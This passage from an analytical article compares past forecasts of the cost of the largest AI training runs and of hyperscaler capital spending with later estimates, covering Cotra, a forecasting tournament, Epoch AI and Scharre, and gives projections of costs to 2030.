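| Forecast | Predicted cost | Estimated cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Cotra's conservative figure, for 2025 | $300 million | $490 million | 1.6 times too low |
| Tournament median, for 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | 11 times too low |
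| Tournament's most aggressive figure, for 2024 | $70 million | $390 million | 5.6 times too low |

Cotra gave the forecast in 2020 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise the error from a factor of 2 to about 2.5. Cotra still did much better than the tournament, despite forecasting two years earlier and for a later date. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5, $130 million, is above the tournament's highest figure. Grok 4 also cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050.

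Cotra's path was less accurate in its first years. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Tournament participants used a figure of about $4.6 million for the cost of GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Cotra was also counting secret runs, so a larger one may have gone unnoticed. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra wrote that a $1 billion run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

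Cotra's path probably rises too slowly from 2025 onwards. It doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year, while even the slowest recent estimates have the cost of the most expensive training run doubling every year. If that cost doubled annually from Grok 4's level, it would exceed Cotra's path by about mid-2027.

### Why was the tournament so low?

Participants mostly started from the known cost of recent models and multiplied it by a modest factor. Several believed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. But the question also covered unreleased models, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. That run cost about $40 million, so the median forecast for 2024 was out of date almost as soon as participants submitted it.

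The participants had sensible reasons for expecting slow growth. Meta and Google were cutting costs. New research from DeepMind suggested that developers had made models too large for the available text, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Others thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the demand for larger models. They underestimated how much developers would pay for better results once each dollar bought more compute.

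A discredited trend may have made this worse. In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. One tournament team calculated that at that pace a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could afford. The team was right to reject that pace, but it could have forecast slower growth instead of almost none. Later work found that compute had been doubling about every six months, and Epoch AI's overview cites evidence that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it.

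Discussion doesn't seem to have made the forecasts more accurate. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament, moving away from the right answer.

The participants underestimated other kinds of AI progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group's median didn't beat it.

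### How much does the spending path change the date of transformative AI?

In Cotra's model, the chance that a developer can afford transformative AI by 2050 is about 46%. Hadshar replaced Cotra's assumptions about spending, hardware prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' figures and kept the rest of the model.

| Inputs | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 46% | 2050 |
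| Tournament, most aggressive | 32% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, median | 20% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, most conservative | 7% | after 2100 |

Using the median inputs moves the forecast date for transformative AI about 40 years later. Hadshar found that, of the inputs that changed, the doubling time of spending made the largest difference, but didn't publish a date for transformative AI with only spending changed.

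In 2050, Cotra's path allows about 1,800 times as much spending on a run as the tournament's path, a gap of nearly 11 doublings. Suppose the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and algorithms halve the compute needed every three years, both in line with Cotra's assumptions. Together with the slow growth in spending, these improvements would close the gap in about 13 years. That is a rough minimum for the delay, which is probably longer in the full model because Cotra assumed that improvements in both hardware and algorithms would eventually level off.

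The delay also depends on how much compute transformative AI needs. If it needs far less than Cotra thought, a developer can afford it soon on either path, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, found that Cotra had been close on willingness to spend but had expected algorithms to become only 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data put the annual gain at 200%, or 3-fold. Over five years, that difference put the forecast of effective compute off by a factor of about 65, compared with about 2 for the cost of the largest training run. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* found a similar problem in a later model by Tom Davidson, which projected that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year when the actual rate was about 12-fold.

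### Later extrapolations

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. The most expensive run in the data was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million in mid-2022. Costs had grown 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems, and at that rate a run would cost $233 billion in 2032. Costs had grown only 1.6-fold a year among the 25 largest systems, which would delay a run of that cost until 2047.

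Cottier adjusted his best guess for costs missing from the data and for an expected slowdown. He started at $380 million in 2025 (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion) and assumed growth of 1.6-fold a year, which gave a date of 2040 (interval 2033 to 2062).

The $380 million forecast was very good, within about a quarter of Grok 4's cost, but the forecast growth rate now looks too low. Starting from Grok 4's cost, a training run would reach $233 billion in 2032 if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, or in 2034 if they doubled every year. The 2032 date matches Cottier's simple extrapolation, but partly by luck, because that extrapolation gave less than $100 million for mid-2025, about a fifth of Grok 4's cost, and assumed faster growth from then on.

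Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank CNAS, started from a cost of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. Compute in the largest runs was doubling every 7 months and performance per dollar every 25.2 months. The doubling time of cost follows from the difference between the two rates:

*1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/25.2) = 9.7 months*

Scharre's faster projection puts the cost at $280 million in 2024, $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. In the slower one, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, and the cost reaches $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2033. Scharre presented both as illustrations of what would happen under given assumptions, and they should be judged that way.

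The first date has passed, and $280 million is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate for GPT-4.5. For 2025, the faster path implies about $660 million and the slower one about $410 million, and Grok 4 falls between them. For 2026, they imply $1.5 billion and $720 million. No public estimate of a 2026 run reaches either figure, but labs now disclose so little that the slower path could easily be right.

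Scharre's affordability limit has done less well. He assumed that a large company could afford tens of billions of dollars a year for training, and that governments would have to pay for anything beyond that. The evidence was sound at the time, since Meta planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2024. Two years later, Meta planned to invest about four times as much. A limit based on a company's current budget can quickly become too low if the company's revenue and share price are rising.

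The most detailed of these projections is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI expects training costs to keep growing 2- to 3-fold a year, with 2.5-fold as the central rate. The largest run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP on a cluster costing roughly $200 billion. Epoch AI examined whether supplies of data, chips and power could sustain this trend and found no clear obstacle before 2030. It considered investment the main uncertainty.

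It is too early to judge the forecast for 2030, but the first year's results are mixed. AI developers' revenue has grown faster than the 3-fold annual rate that Epoch AI used in arguing that they could afford the investment. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.3-fold in the forecast. But the largest known training run is still Grok 4's, although training compute was expected to grow 4- to 5-fold a year. Developers have spent at least as much as expected overall, but apparently less of it on a single training run.

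### Why do analysts keep underestimating capex?

Financial analysts' forecasts of capital spending in 2026 were far too low, even though the analysts had an easier task than Cotra. They were forecasting the spending of a few public companies, which publish results every quarter and usually say what they plan to spend that year.

| When analysts made the forecast | Hyperscaler capex expected in 2026 |
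|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion |
| Late 2025 | $518 billion |
| November 2025 | about $600 billion |
| January 2026 | about $620 billion |
| After results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | about $750 billion |
| August 2026 | about $800 billion |

The first two figures come from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which reports that the average forecast had risen 65% since the start of the year, to $518 billion. The next three are estimates for five companies by the credit research firm CreditSights, from *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*. The last adds the $330 billion spent in the first half of 2026 to the $469 billion that analysts expected for the second half, according to *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). The groups of companies may differ slightly, but that can't explain a 2.5-fold rise. In August, Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*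 (2026) also found that planned spending for 2026 was more than 150% above the first estimates.

Forecasts made just before 2026 began were wrong too. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported in December that the five largest companies would spend over $600 billion, with about three-quarters of it on AI. The actual total will probably be about a third higher. CreditSights had forecast more spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta than most analysts had, but all three announced plans to spend even more than it had estimated.

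Analysts have repeatedly assumed that spending growth was about to slow. In late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, they expected the hyperscalers' annual spending growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, growth was 84% in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasts have been too low probably in part because analysts rely on the companies' own plans, which rarely cover more than a year. Companies may also prefer to reveal increases gradually, since announcing a very large budget early can lower their share price. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July. Rising chip prices probably also raised spending.

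A simple extrapolation would have been closer than the analysts' forecast for 2026, but still far too low. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives spending of $97 billion for 2020 and $241 billion for 2024. Two more years of growth at the same rate gives $380 billion for 2026, compared with the analysts' $314 billion at the start of 2025. Using only the most recent year's growth would have been much more accurate in 2025, when it gave $718 billion for 2026. But that method would have failed in early 2024, because spending had just fallen from $159 billion to $154 billion. It would have predicted another small fall, but spending rose 56%.

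### What do forecasts for 2027 to 2030 depend on?

Forecasters broadly agree about capex in 2027. JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs expect at least $1 trillion, according to Kindig, and Vanguard's figures give an average forecast of about $1.1 trillion. The 2027 forecasts are the most reliable of the current ones, because the companies have already announced increases and ordered much of the equipment. The outcome depends mainly on whether suppliers can deliver, and shortages of chips or power could push some of the spending into 2028. If three-quarters of the $1.1 trillion goes on AI, it would pay for about 22 gigawatts of data centres.

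Analysts' forecasts for the following years are much more doubtful. In Vanguard's figures, capex levels off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Growth would thus stop abruptly after spending nearly doubled in 2026. This is plausible if customers' spending on AI soon grows too slowly to pay for more data centres. But analysts have expected a slowdown before, and the average forecast for 2027 has risen by 183% per company, compared with a normal revision of 33% over the past decade. If capex instead grew 26% a year after 2027, as it did from 2020 to 2024, it would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2030. A range of $1.2 trillion to $2.2 trillion for 2030 seems more sensible than either figure alone, although a financial crisis could push spending well below it.

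The two largest independent labs can't keep growing at their current rates until 2030. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, growing 4-fold annually, and OpenAI spends about $50 billion, growing 3-fold. If both rates continued, the two labs would together be spending about $1.1 trillion a year by late 2028, nearly as much as analysts expect all the hyperscalers to invest. Epoch AI notes that their growth would then depend on the world's total production. A forecast for the labs after 2028 therefore depends mostly on how fast chipmakers and builders can expand, and long lead times may limit that expansion.

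Forecasts of the largest single run in 2030 differ by far more.

| Forecast | Largest run in 2030 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament median | $57 million | Costs hardly grow |
| Cottier's best guess | $3.8 billion | Growth slows to 1.6-fold a year |
| Scharre's slower path | about $4 billion | The doubling time lengthens steadily |
| Cotra | $5.7 billion | Spending doubles every two years |
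| Scharre's constant growth | $50 billion | The trend up to 2023 continues |
| Epoch AI's rates, from Grok 4's cost | $16 billion to $119 billion | Investors keep funding larger runs |

The tournament's figure has already proved wrong. At Epoch AI's central rate of 2.5-fold, the run would cost about $48 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own estimate of a $200 billion cluster. A two-month run, which Epoch AI considers typical, would account for only about $8 billion of such a cluster's cost if the hardware lasted four years.

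A reasonable central range for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 is therefore $8 billion to $50 billion, provided that labs still find it worthwhile to put so much compute into one model. If other labs shrink their final runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, the largest run could cost far less than $8 billion, even in a year when the industry spends $2 trillion.
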